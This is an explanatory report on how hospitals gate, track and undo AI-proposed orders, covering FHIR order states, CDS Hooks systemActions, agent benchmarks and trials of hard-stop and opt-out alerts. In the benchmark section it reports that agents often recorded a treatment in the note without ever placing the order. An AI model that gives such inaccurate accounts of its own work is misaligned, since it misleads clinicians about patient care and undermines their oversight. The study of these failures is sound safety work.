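# Approval Gates, Partial Execution and Rollback for AI-Proposed Hospital Orders

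## How a hospital order is carried out and where AI enters

A hospital order is an instruction, issued on a clinician's authority, to give a patient a drug or carry out a test, procedure or referral. Clinicians write, sign and track orders in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system. AI software now drafts some orders, and researchers are testing AI agents (programs built on language models that act through other software) that can write orders into a record themselves.

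An approval gate stops an order from taking effect until someone meets a stated condition, usually by signing the order. Partial execution means that some steps of an intended change have taken effect and others have not. Rollback means returning to an earlier state, which is easy for a database entry but often impossible once a drug is in a patient's blood.

### The path of one drug order

Suppose a patient on a general ward has a serious skin infection, and the physician decides to give vancomycin, an antibiotic infused slowly into a vein. Details differ between hospitals and countries, but an electronic order follows roughly these steps.

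The physician opens the order-entry screen of the EHR, picks the drug and fills in the dose, route, frequency and start time. This is a proposed order, and nobody should act on it until the physician authorises it by signing. A nurse or trainee can often prepare the entry for the physician to sign, a practice much older than AI. Once the physician signs, the EHR marks the order active and sends it to the people who will carry it out.

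A pharmacist sees the order next. Depending on the hospital, the pharmacy system is either a module of the EHR or another company's product that receives a copy of the order as a message. The pharmacist compares the dose with the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs, then verifies the order or phones the physician to change it. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, so the treatment usually also needs blood tests of the drug level. These tests are separate orders that go to the laboratory's own system.

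The drug comes either from the central pharmacy, where a technician prepares the bag and a pharmacist checks it, or from an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked, computerised cupboard on the ward. The cabinet runs its own software and keeps its own list of the drugs each patient may have, which the pharmacy system updates. Many cabinets have an override that lets a nurse take certain drugs in an emergency before a pharmacist has verified the order.

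At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the bag. The scanning software compares both with the electronic medication administration record, the part of the EHR that lists which doses are due and when, and warns of a mismatch. The nurse then sets the infusion pump. Modern pumps carry a drug library, a table of dose and rate limits that pharmacy staff maintain, and give a warning or block the infusion when a setting falls outside those limits. Where the hospital has linked its pumps to the EHR, the scan sends the ordered settings to the pump and the nurse confirms them. Elsewhere, the nurse types them in, and the pump has no connection to the order. Finally, the nurse charts the dose as given.

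By now, one decision has passed through the EHR, the pharmacy system, the laboratory system, the cabinet, the scanner and the pump. Several of these keep their own copy of it, and the copies can disagree. If the physician stops the vancomycin at noon, the EHR shows the change at once, but the cabinet may still list the drug until it receives a message, and the pump keeps running until a nurse stops it.

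The checks also differ in what they can catch. The pharmacist judges whether the order makes sense for this patient. The scan and the pump limits mostly test whether staff are carrying out the signed order faithfully and within general bounds. An order that is wrong but plausible can pass all of these checks, so it matters that AI has entered at the first step.

### Order drafting in current products

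The clearest example of a shipped product is the Clinical AI Agent from Oracle, a large EHR vendor. On 2 February 2026, Oracle added order creation to the product for customers in the United States (Oracle, 2026). The software processes the conversation between clinician and patient during an appointment, identifies what the clinician has decided to do next, and drafts the matching orders for a physician to review and approve. The drafts cover laboratory tests, imaging, new and repeat prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* also lists referrals.

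Oracle says the software completes each draft order using the patient's order history, the physician's saved favourites and the organisation's ordering preferences. Some fields may therefore come from past habit rather than from anything said in the room, and the approving physician has to check those as well. Oracle calls the drafts highly accurate but gives no error rate. It also reports more than 200,000 hours saved, but that figure covers documentation time since the agent's launch over a year earlier, so it does not measure how well the new order drafting works.

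An appointment is usually an outpatient visit, where fewer checks follow the physician's approval than on a ward. A prescription from a clinic goes to a pharmacy and then home with the patient, so no nurse scans a wristband and no pump enforces a limit.

Epic, whose EHR many of the largest American hospitals use, has been moving in the same direction, but there is less public evidence that its charting tool, Chart with Art, drafts orders in routine use than there is for Oracle's. Chart with Art uses the same kind of ambient recording. In *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*, Pennic (2026) reported the tool's launch for inpatient nurses at a Florida hospital in July. A newer product, Ergo Visit, compiles information from across the patient's record and guides the clinician through an outpatient visit. When Hughes (2026) described it in August, in *Epic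 targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, one health system, Ochsner Health in Louisiana, had gone live with it and five physicians elsewhere were piloting it.

Epic's more ambitious plans are at an earlier stage. In October, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the company was exploring agents to help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays. Epic launched a feature called Connectors the same month. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that the feature lets Epic's AI tools, and agents that hospitals build, retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Connectors is a general link rather than an ordering product, but a task that spans two companies' software can finish in one and fail in the other.

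Hospitals and clinics can use AI today to write drafts, which a clinician must approve before they reach the patient. Agents that conduct routine visits are still only planned.

### How researchers test agents that write orders

Most tests of agents that write orders themselves use one of two benchmarks. Both give the agent a simulated record system built on FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health records between systems. In FHIR, each order has a status, such as draft or active.

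*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 tasks written by two internal-medicine physicians and based on the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients. In a typical task, the agent must look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order 10 milliequivalents of replacement potassium for every 0.1 below the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5 and a result of 3.1, the right order is 40 milliequivalents. The hospital context supplied with the task includes the drug code and the dosing rule. The agent has at most eight rounds, and in each it can send a read request, send a write request or finish.

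The write requests never reach the server. The test software confirms only that the request is in a valid data format, returns a success message, and keeps the transcript. Hand-written rules later check whether the order had the right contents. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and saving the writes would have required a fresh server for every task. The design can catch a wrong dose, but it cannot show what an agent does when a record system rejects an order. An agent that tried to read its own order back would also not find it.

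*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) removed that shortcut. Each of its 100 tasks runs on its own server, which saves what the agent writes, and grading software then queries the server for the resulting orders. The tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician asks a specialist a question, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. Each takes an average of 27 tool calls. The agent has to find the relevant data, reason about it, place orders and write a note, and 670 checkpoints across the benchmark measure its progress. Code grades the orders, while a language model with a written marking scheme grades much of the reasoning and documentation.

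In one sample task on the project's website, a patient with adrenal insufficiency reports worsening fatigue. Liu and colleagues set six checkpoints for the task, including a specific new hydrocortisone dose, a cardiology referral that must exist on the server, and a plan in case the symptoms persist. A model must meet all six to pass the task, and Claude Opus 4.6 met two.

The scores below come from several groups that used different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

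| Model | How it acted | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Direct requests | 69.7% | – | Jiang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct requests | 91.3% | 6.0% | Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct requests | 89.4% | 46.3% | Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct requests | 93.7% | – | Chen and colleagues |
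| Cura 1T | Direct requests | 94.0% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Mouse and keyboard, about a tenth of the tasks | 100% | 10% | Qiao and colleagues |
| Best model on the full task set | Mouse and keyboard | 87.0% | 3.0% | Qiao and colleagues |

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the mid-2026 MedAgentBench figures in *Cura 1T*, a company's paper on its own medical model. They ran the tasks against a live server and found that their base model often chose the right clinical action but sent a write that failed because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. They then trained the model on synthetic examples of these writes, and this training accounts for much of its high score. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures, from November, in *MedUIGym*. Their agents worked from screenshots and clicked through a simulated EHR as a clinician would.

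### What the scores mean for live use

Current models can place a single, well-specified order. On MedAgentBench, the best score through direct requests rose from about 70% to 94% in under two years, leaving little room for improvement. Longer tasks can still be difficult. *Medmarks* (2026), a benchmark collection, describes a second version of the test that adds 300 multi-step tasks. On Qiao and colleagues' samples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 90.0% on the first version to 26.7% on the second. GPT-6.1 Terra fell only to 86.7%, so not all models share this weakness.

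PhysicianBench scores understate the quality of the underlying work because one omission fails the whole task. Tasks average 6.7 checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one independently 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks, which is GPT-5.5's score. This is only a rough guide, because real checkpoints are not independent. GPT-5.5's score dates from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Terra's 10% can't serve as a newer estimate because it comes from about ten tasks and a harder way of working.

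Hospitals can learn more from the kinds of failure than from the totals. About half of all failed checkpoints in Liu and colleagues' tests were failures of clinical reasoning, and just under a fifth were failures to carry out an action. When they looked closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they found that the most common action failure was writing the correct step in the note but never creating the order. Anyone reading that note would believe the treatment was under way. Agents that use a mouse and keyboard also make other errors. Qiao and colleagues found that one model aimed actions at the wrong control or record in 98 of the 601 tasks it attempted.

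Consistency is also poor, which matters because a patient's task is run only once. GPT-5.5 had a 57% chance of completing a PhysicianBench task at least once in three runs, but only a 28% chance of completing it all three times.

A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) kept models, tasks and tools fixed and added a layer of software that tracks the workflow, verifies important actions and enforces permissions. The rate of success within three attempts rose in 19 of 24 combinations of model and test environment. A hospital that buys an agent also buys the software around its model, so a score published for the model alone may be too high or too low for that agent.

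These tests leave out much of what happens in live use. Liu and colleagues leave inpatient care to future work, and neither benchmark follows an order to a pharmacist, a cabinet or a pump. In PhysicianBench an order stops at the record, and in MedAgentBench it doesn't get that far. Neither test deliberately makes the server lose a request or fail halfway through a change. Neither includes a clinician who reviews the draft, as the products on sale do, so the scores don't show whether a physician with a drafting tool makes fewer mistakes than a physician alone. A failure rate of 6% could also consist of malformed requests that any server would refuse, or of well-formed orders for the wrong dose. Kameron Black, a co-author of MedAgentBench, said in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) that hospitals need to know what types of error such agents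 make, as well as how often, before anyone uses them.

For the patient on vancomycin, there are two practical questions. The first is who must approve a drafted order before it takes effect, what checks must come first, and how carefully the approver must review it. The second is what happens if only part of the order takes effect, for example if the antibiotic is running but nobody has ordered the blood tests needed to use it safely.

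## Proposed, authorised and carried out: the states of an order

A physician who says "the vancomycin's ordered" could mean that a colleague has suggested it, that someone has signed the order, or that the drug is on its way. A signed order gives permission to treat the patient, which a suggestion does not, but the drug may still be in the pharmacy. A charted dose shows that a nurse gave the drug, but not on whose authority. Colleagues can usually resolve the ambiguity by asking each other, but software has only the record, so the record has to store each of these facts separately.

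FHIR, a standard published by the organisation HL7, does this with separate kinds of entry. A request records what someone wants or has authorised, a Task tracks the work of carrying it out, and an event, such as the record of a dose, shows what happened. HL7's *Pattern Request* sets out the template for requests, which drug orders (MedicationRequest) and orders for tests and referrals (ServiceRequest) follow with some variations. The template belongs to release 6 of FHIR, which is still a draft; HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* lists release 5 as the current version.

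### Intent: how much authority a request carries

Every request has an intent field, and its main values are proposal, plan and order. HL7's *Order Initiation*, part of a draft guide to order workflows, defines them by the authority each carries. A proposal is a suggestion from a person or program, with no commitment to making it happen. A plan is an intention to make sure something happens, but it doesn't authorise anyone else to act. An order demands the action and authorises it.

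The intent of a request cannot change, except to a narrower version of the same value. When a physician approves a proposal, the EHR must therefore create a new request with the intent "order". A field called basedOn in the new request points back to the proposal. This is useful for AI drafts because it preserves both halves of the decision. If the software proposed 40 milliequivalents of potassium and the physician ordered 20, the record holds both figures. (An order that takes over from an earlier order uses a different field, called replaces.)

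FHIR does not require a person to be responsible for an order. Each request can name a requester, whom HL7 describes as responsible for its activation, but the requester can be a device as well as a practitioner. A hospital that wants a clinician to be responsible for every order has to enforce that rule itself.

### Status: whether the authority is in force

The status field records whether a request is in force. Its main values are draft, active, on-hold, revoked and completed. Another value, entered-in-error, marks entries made by mistake. HL7 describes a draft drug order as not yet "actionable", for example because it still needs a sign-off. Drug orders use two codes in place of revoked. An order is "cancelled" if the prescriber withdraws it before the patient has had any dose. It is "stopped", according to HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, if the prescriber permanently ends it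 before the patient has had every dose.

Because intent and status are separate fields, software can store a proposed order in two ways. In HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, another draft guide, decision-support software writes proposals, which a clinician then turns into orders. The software can instead write an entry with the intent "order" and the status "draft". Signing then only changes the status to "active" and creates no second entry, so the software's original dose survives only if the EHR keeps earlier versions. HL7 says a request's summary of key events may leave out changes to drafts, so a hospital that wants to count how often physicians correct the software should check what its EHR keeps.

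An order's status values aren't meant to show how far treatment has got. An active vancomycin order may be one the pharmacy has never seen or one that has been running for three days. HL7 kept progress out of the status field for several reasons. Some authorised care never goes ahead. A laboratory may reject a test that a second laboratory then accepts, and the record needs to show both outcomes. A patient may collect only one of several authorised supplies of a drug. The requester has often signed the order, so a pharmacist who edited it to show progress would be altering a signed document. Progress can also involve too many small steps, such as collecting and transporting a specimen, to fit into a short list of codes.

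For the same reasons, only the requester should change the status. The requester marks an order as completed after deciding that the work has been done, or done closely enough. If the requester isn't told the outcome, the order may stay active indefinitely. The codes for drug orders don't fully separate the status of the order from what was carried out, because choosing correctly between "cancelled" and "stopped" requires knowing whether the patient has had a dose.

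FHIR describes these states but does little to enforce them. A system can create an order as active, with no draft stage. HL7 notes that a generic FHIR server could let someone change the patient or the quantity on a completed order. The EHR vendor or the hospital therefore has to add the rules for any approval gate.

### The Task: who is doing the work

HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows* treats a FHIR request as a provider's authorisation for care to go ahead. Despite its name, the request does not ask anyone to carry out that care. In *Response to a CommunicationRequest?*, a contributor to a FHIR developers' forum gives the example of a prescription that the patient should fill only if the symptoms haven't improved in three days. The prescription is active once the physician signs it, but the pharmacy shouldn't start work on it yet.

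The pharmacy needs a signal separate from the order itself before it begins work. HL7 recognises three ways to send one: a tag on the order that marks it as actionable, a message or similar command, or a Task. The Task's focus field points to the order, its owner field names whoever currently has the job, and its status moves through values such as requested, accepted, in-progress and completed. The businessStatus field holds local detail such as "awaiting stock".

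Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) writes guides to using health-data standards. Its draft *Status and Workflow Management* applies this scheme to prescriptions. Under the draft, only the party that placed an order may modify it, so a pharmacist who wants a different dose sends the prescriber a Task asking for the change, much as they would phone today.

Releasing an order in FHIR therefore involves both changing its status to active and using a Task, tag or message to request that it be carried out. Either can happen without the other.

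### CDS Hooks: advice from outside the EHR

An EHR can also take advice from other companies' software through HL7's *CDS Hooks* standard (CDS stands for clinical decision support). At set moments in a clinician's work, called hooks, the EHR sends an outside service information about the patient and the current task. The service should reply in around half a second.

The order-sign hook comes just before approval. According to HL7's *Order Sign*, it fires when a clinician is ready to sign. At that point, details such as the dose and route are complete, but new orders are still drafts. The EHR sends the service all the unsigned orders from that session. The hook can also fire when a clinician revises an order and signs it again.

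The service usually replies with cards. A card has a one-sentence summary and an urgency level, and it may offer suggestions. Each suggestion contains one or more actions that create, update or delete an entry in the record. A clinician who accepts a suggestion accepts all its actions together. The clinician can also dismiss the card, with or without giving a reason, or ignore it. The EHR can report acceptances and dismissals to the service, but it doesn't report ignored cards, so the service's figures may leave out much of the advice clinicians passed over.

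A card doesn't block an order. HL7's *Change Log* shows that version 1.0 renamed the highest urgency level for cards from "hard-stop", the usual term for a gate that the person ordering cannot click past, to "critical". The EHR may use the level to sort or colour the cards. Whether a clinician can proceed despite a card depends on how the vendor and the hospital have set up the EHR.

### Why systemActions decides whether there is a gate

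Since version 2.0 of CDS Hooks, a service's reply can also contain a list called systemActions. The actions in it have the same format as those in a card, but the EHR may apply them without asking anyone. In shortened form, a service can put the same action in either of two places:

```
"cards": [{ "suggestions": [{ "actions": [ACTION] }] }]

"systemActions": [ACTION]
```

If the service puts an action to create an active order for 40 milliequivalents of potassium chloride in a card, the order is not created until a clinician accepts it. If the service puts the same action under systemActions, an EHR that applies such actions will create the order immediately. The drug and dose are the same in both cases, so a committee that reviewed only the quality of the software's recommendations could approve the product without noticing that it had no approval gate. Under a change request submitted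 to HL7, the standard would explicitly require systemActions for changes meant to happen without review and card suggestions for changes that need it.

The EHR controls whether a system action is applied, so a hospital can refuse them all. If the status inside the action makes the order a draft, a clinician still has to sign it. Even so, changing an existing draft at order-sign is risky, because the clinician has probably finished reading it. If the EHR then applied a new dose without showing it, the clinician would sign for a dose they had never seen.

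HL7's *Narrative Conformance Statements* (2026) lists the rules of a US guide for checking insurance cover. EHRs must be able to store an insurer's coverage notes on an order without user intervention, and users must be able to view them. However, a system action that adds these notes may not change anything else in the order. An insurer that wants to propose a different order has to send a suggestion. A hospital could set the same limit for AI, so that software may annotate an order by itself but needs a clinician's acceptance to change the drug, dose or timing.

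CDS Hooks is likely to spread in the United States regardless of what hospitals decide about AI. According to *HTI-4 Overview and Key Dates for Certification Program*, a federal summary, developers who want certification for this kind of insurance check must also certify their support for CDS Hooks. A hospital's EHR may then be able to apply system actions before the hospital has decided which ones to allow.

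### A potassium replacement from start to finish

The table adapts MedAgentBench's low-potassium example, which calls for 40 milliequivalents of potassium, to a patient who takes it by mouth as two doses of 20. It follows the proposal route, with field values based on HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows* and the draft guides from HL7 and IHE.

| Step | Proposal | Order | Task | Dose records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
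| Software suggests potassium | intent: proposal; status: draft, then active | – | – | – |
| Physician accepts the suggestion | active | intent: order; status: draft; basedOn: the proposal | – | – |
| Physician signs | completed | active | – | – |
| EHR asks the pharmacy for the drug | completed | active | status: requested; focus: the order; owner: pharmacy | – |
| Pharmacist takes on the work | completed | active | accepted, then in-progress | – |
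| Nurse gives the first dose | completed | active | in-progress; owner: nurse; businessStatus: "one of two doses given" | one, completed |
| Nurse gives the second dose | completed | active | completed | two, completed |
| Physician confirms that treatment is finished | completed | completed | completed | two, completed |

The order-sign hook fires between the second and third steps. An outside service might return a card suggesting a repeat potassium test that evening. If the physician accepts, the EHR drafts a separate test order, which goes through its own states.

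Once signed, the order has the status "active" until the physician closes it, so the order alone doesn't show whether the patient has taken none, half or all of the potassium. If the physician paused the order after the first dose, its status would change to "on-hold", and then either back to "active" or to "stopped". If the physician withdrew it before the first dose, its status would change to "cancelled".

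HL7's documents differ on when an order is complete. In *Pattern Request*, the requester decides. In the sample code of the *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, saving the first event based on an order sets the order to completed, even if that event is still in preparation. Under that code, the potassium order would be marked "completed" before the patient had swallowed the first dose. Software that reads orders from several systems can't assume that "completed" means the same thing in each.

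### Cases where the record and the ward disagree

An order can be signed and never reach the pharmacy, because signing it and asking the pharmacy to fill it are separate steps in the table. The order is active, so it looks normal on the physician's screen. If the pharmacy's system fails to pick up a Task, the Task stays at "requested", and the EHR can alert someone after a set time. HL7 lists explicit acknowledgement and the recipient's ability to refuse as advantages of the Task, but warns that Tasks add complexity. In HL7's simpler method, the receiving system checks for newly tagged orders, and the order looks the same whether or not the pharmacy has found it. FHIR can therefore expose a lost order, but only if the hospital uses Tasks or some other acknowledgement and has someone watching for orders that don't move. Even then, the hospital wouldn't detect the failure seen in PhysicianBench,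 where agents described a treatment in the note but never created the order, because there would be no request for a Task to point to.

Verbal orders fit the scheme less well. During a cardiac arrest, a physician calls for adrenaline, a nurse gives it, and someone enters the order ten minutes later. The nurse had authority to give the dose, but it was not yet recorded. The *Clinical Practice Guidelines* allow only an active order to lead to an event, so software that applied the rule strictly would prevent staff from charting the dose until the order existed. FHIR itself has no such rule, but it defines an active order's authoredOn date as the date of activation. An accurate date therefore makes the nurse appear to have acted without authority, while a backdated one hides the delay. A written note can explain what happened, though software may not take it into account.

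The gap also creates a risk of a second dose. The record may show neither the order nor the adrenaline for ten minutes, and an AI system that read it during that time could propose the drug again. Once someone enters the order, it looks as if it still needs to be carried out unless they also link it to the dose already given.

A nurse might also act on a draft, for example by seeing the software's potassium order on a list, taking potassium from the ward's supply and giving it before anyone signs. FHIR defines a draft as not yet actionable, but that status alone doesn't prevent a nurse from giving the drug. The patient's protection depends on whether nurses' worklists show unsigned drafts, and on whether the bedside scan checks the drug against signed orders only. HL7 classes status as a field that modifies the meaning of the rest of the entry, so a screen that shows the drug and dose without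 the status is misleading.

If the physician signs the draft later, the finished record looks almost normal, with an active order and a completed dose. Only the timestamps show that the dose was given before the signature. A hospital that uses AI drafts can search for this pattern, but the search will also find every verbal order entered late, so staff need a consistent way to mark those.

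## Kinds of approval gate and what each costs

A FHIR record can show that a potassium order is still a draft, but the hospital must decide who may sign it, what that person should see before signing and what happens if nobody looks at it. An approval gate involves at least six separate design choices, so two hospitals could both promise that a clinician approves every AI draft and still protect their patients to very different degrees.

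### Six choices in designing a gate

The first choice is the trigger, the rule for which orders the gate stops. A hospital can stop every order that software drafts, or only those that involve a particular drug, a risky pair of drugs or an abnormal test result. It can also use the software's own confidence as the trigger. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI prescribing, describes a gate at which an agent halts and sends the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. Such a gate works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that orders the software rates as 95% certain are right about 95% of the time. Because calibration doesn't measure how dangerous the other 5% are, low confidence is a sensible reason to stop additional orders, but a high score is a poor reason to let a dangerous drug through.

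The hospital also chooses who approves a proposed order. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) describes a design in which the software creates no order and sends no pharmacy message until a clinician approves the change in writing. If the drug has a narrow margin between an effective and a harmful dose, a second clinician must independently review the change and co-sign it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed control system for clinical AI, requires a named human owner for each proposal. Without a named owner, each team member can assume that a colleague has dealt with the proposal.

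The approver also needs the right information, which for a potassium draft means at least the latest potassium result and its time, the patient's kidney function and any potassium already given. *ClinGuard* requires a pointer to the source of every claim the software makes. *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), a hospital safety guide from the US health-IT office, ONC, recommends that AI advice come with an explanation of how the model reached it. Each extra item takes time to read, so a longer display doesn't always lead to a better review.

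If nobody answers, the order can wait, lapse, pass to someone else or take effect. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes a design for software that manages chronic disease. When an action is close to the risk threshold, or the agent is only moderately confident, the software recommends a decision and goes ahead if the clinician doesn't reply within a set time. Above the threshold, it does nothing until the clinician has reviewed the case. The drawback of the time limit is that more orders would go through unread on busy nights, when clinicians most need a check. *ClinGuard* is stricter. It never counts unresolved uncertainty as approval, and it requires an escalation route for every type of case.

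Approvals can go out of date. Suppose a physician signs for 40 milliequivalents of potassium at 9 a.m. because the patient's level is 3.1. The pharmacy is slow, and by 1 p.m. a new result shows 4.2. The signature is still valid in the record, although the reason for it is gone. A hospital could make approvals expire after a fixed time or when a relevant fact changes. A time limit is easier to build, while an event-based limit needs software that tracks which facts the approval depended on. Both can cause missed doses if an approval lapses overnight and nobody notices, so the system should alert someone when an approval expires. Unsigned drafts need a limit as well, since a physician may open a draft hours after the software wrote it.

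Finally, someone must be able to override the gate when it is wrong, perhaps by typing a reason, calling a pharmacist or getting a senior physician's signature. *ClinGuard* proposes that hospitals track how often staff override the gate and how often it escalates cases needlessly, and compare those figures with the near misses it catches. A high override rate may mean that the gate is stopping too many sound orders, or that staff have got used to clicking past it.

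### Four common gates compared

Hospitals already use four gates that could apply to orders drafted by AI. ONC uses "hard stop" for alerts that require the clinician to document a reason for overriding them, but in the table it means only a block that the person ordering cannot click past.

| | Hard stop | Dismissible warning | Signature queue | Opt-out order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule, such as a forbidden pair of drugs | A rule, usually a broader one | Every drafted order | A patient who meets set criteria |
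| Who decides | Someone other than the person ordering | The person ordering | The clinician who owns the queue | The clinician who receives the notice |
| What they see | The reason for the block and the way round it | The risk, often with an alternative | The draft and any evidence attached to it | A notice that the order will go ahead |
| If nobody answers | No order | Depends on whether the warning interrupts the order | The order stays a draft | The order takes effect |
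| Expiry | A release should lapse if the patient's condition changes | The response covers only that order | Both drafts and signatures need a limit | The time for cancelling runs out |
| Override | A pharmacist or senior clinician | One click, sometimes with a reason | Another authorised clinician can sign | The clinician cancels or the patient declines |
| Main cost | Delay to treatment the patient needs | Interruptions, which clinicians learn to dismiss | Unsigned work and outdated drafts | Unwanted orders that nobody read |

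A hospital in New York State tried a warning and then a hard stop to reduce unnecessary tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. Laxatives can prompt these tests by causing diarrhoea. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, found that 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had taken laxatives in the previous 48 hours. The hospital first added a warning, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it, but the hospital's standardised infection rate didn't change. The rate fell after the hospital blocked the test for patients on laxatives.

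That result favours the hard stop, but the two phases ran one after the other, without randomisation. US hospitals must also report new positive tests and can be penalised for high rates, so blocking tests can lower the reported rate without preventing any infections. The main risk of such a block is a late diagnosis for a patient on laxatives who does have the infection, and the abstract gives no figure for how often this happened.

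Warnings can work when they contain specific information. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus, Kleinman et al., 2024) describes a trial in 59 hospitals, covering 96,451 adults with pneumonia. When a patient's estimated risk of a drug-resistant infection was below 10%, a prompt on the ordering screen recommended a narrower antibiotic. Hospitals with the prompts reduced days of broad-spectrum treatment by 28.4% compared with routine practice, while length of stay and time to intensive care transfer did not change. These hospitals also gave clinicians feedback and education, so the prompts may not account for the whole reduction.

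A signature queue gives the clinician a second chance to think. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert that offered primary care physicians a pre-selected drug order for patients with chronic kidney disease. Physicians signed only about a third of the orders they placed through the alert. The paper interprets most of the unsigned orders as changes of mind, though some physicians may have left the order unfinished. Requiring a signature did not prevent every problem. One patient found losartan listed in a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it. The physician replied that it looked like a misunderstanding and that they had ordered the drug at the last visit.

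### The trial of a near-hard stop

The main evidence that a gate can delay needed treatment comes from a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2010. They studied warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take the two together are much more likely to bleed.

The trial randomised 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, at two Philadelphia hospitals. For half of them, a window blocked the order if they prescribed either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways round the block. The clinician could record that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems, or could call the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's health system,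 calls this a "nearly hard stop" because getting round it was deliberately inconvenient. The other half kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination.

Strom's team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. By this measure, the block was about four times as effective as usual practice, although clinicians still reordered the drug after about 43% of the near-hard-stop alerts.

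The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the near-hard-stop group faced delays in getting drugs they needed promptly, warfarin for two and the antibiotic for the other two. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had "caused harm".

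If the near-hard-stop group had responded at the control group's rate, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have ended in the desired response. The block therefore changed about 85 more decisions, or about 21 for each delayed patient. The prescribing figures don't include how many of those 85 would otherwise have led to bleeding, so they can't establish whether the benefit justified the delays. The outcome measure also counts it as a success when a clinician gives up on a drug the patient needs, because the drug isn't reordered within ten minutes.

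The block's on-screen exception may have been too narrow. It accepted only one reason for combining the drugs, so a clinician with any other good reason had to phone. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year received both drugs, sometimes with justification.

The ethics board at first objected to the trial because the block seemed so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored patients for harm and that the trial ended early if any appeared. A hospital that switches on a hard stop without similar monitoring might never connect a missed dose with the gate. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, but it singled out two harms, the Philadelphia delays and a rise in surgical infections after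 a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

AI agents could make such delays harder to notice. In Philadelphia, the clinician who wanted the drug saw the window that blocked the order. If an agent submits the order and the EHR rejects it, there may be nobody at the screen to see the rejection. Hospitals therefore need to send each rejection to a named clinician as well as to the agent.

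### What silence means when it counts as consent

An opt-out order carries the opposite risk, because it goes ahead unless someone stops it. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of an opt-out order in hospitals. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide what care they want. The trial, in 11 US hospitals, covered patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure.

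The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals begin with usual care and switch to the new system one after another in random order. Under usual care, a clinician had to order the consultation. After the switch, the EHR identified eligible patients and ordered it automatically. Veeva's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services*, a registry entry for the trial, says physicians received an alert and could cancel the order, and that patients or their families could decline.

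The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. With the default order, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and it came an average of 3.4 days after admission instead of 4.6. Median length of stay, the trial's primary outcome, differed by about 0.5%, well within chance. With the default order, more patients left hospital for hospice care or with an order not to attempt resuscitation, while deaths in hospital were similar. McKnight's reports that stays were nearly 10% shorter among patients who received a consultation, but those patients may have differed from the others in many ways, so this comparison doesn't overturn the randomised result.

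McKnight's also reports that clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders. When clinicians had to order consultations themselves, they did so for about one patient in six. So for many patients, the clinician would neither have ordered the consultation nor cancelled it, and the default determined whether it happened. An AI vendor that reported a 90% acceptance rate for opt-out orders would be counting these cases as agreement, even though leaving an order in place doesn't mean the clinician judged it to be right.

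The default also ordered a consultation without ensuring that it took place. Clinicians let most of the orders stand, but more than half the patients had no consultation. The hospitals did not have to hire more palliative care staff, and some families may have declined the consultation.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar default in 15 outpatient cancer clinics. Each Sunday, an algorithm scored the patients due in the following week. Research staff checked the records of those it selected, and the clinician then received a message explaining the referral. Clinicians could opt out but had to give a reason. If they did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

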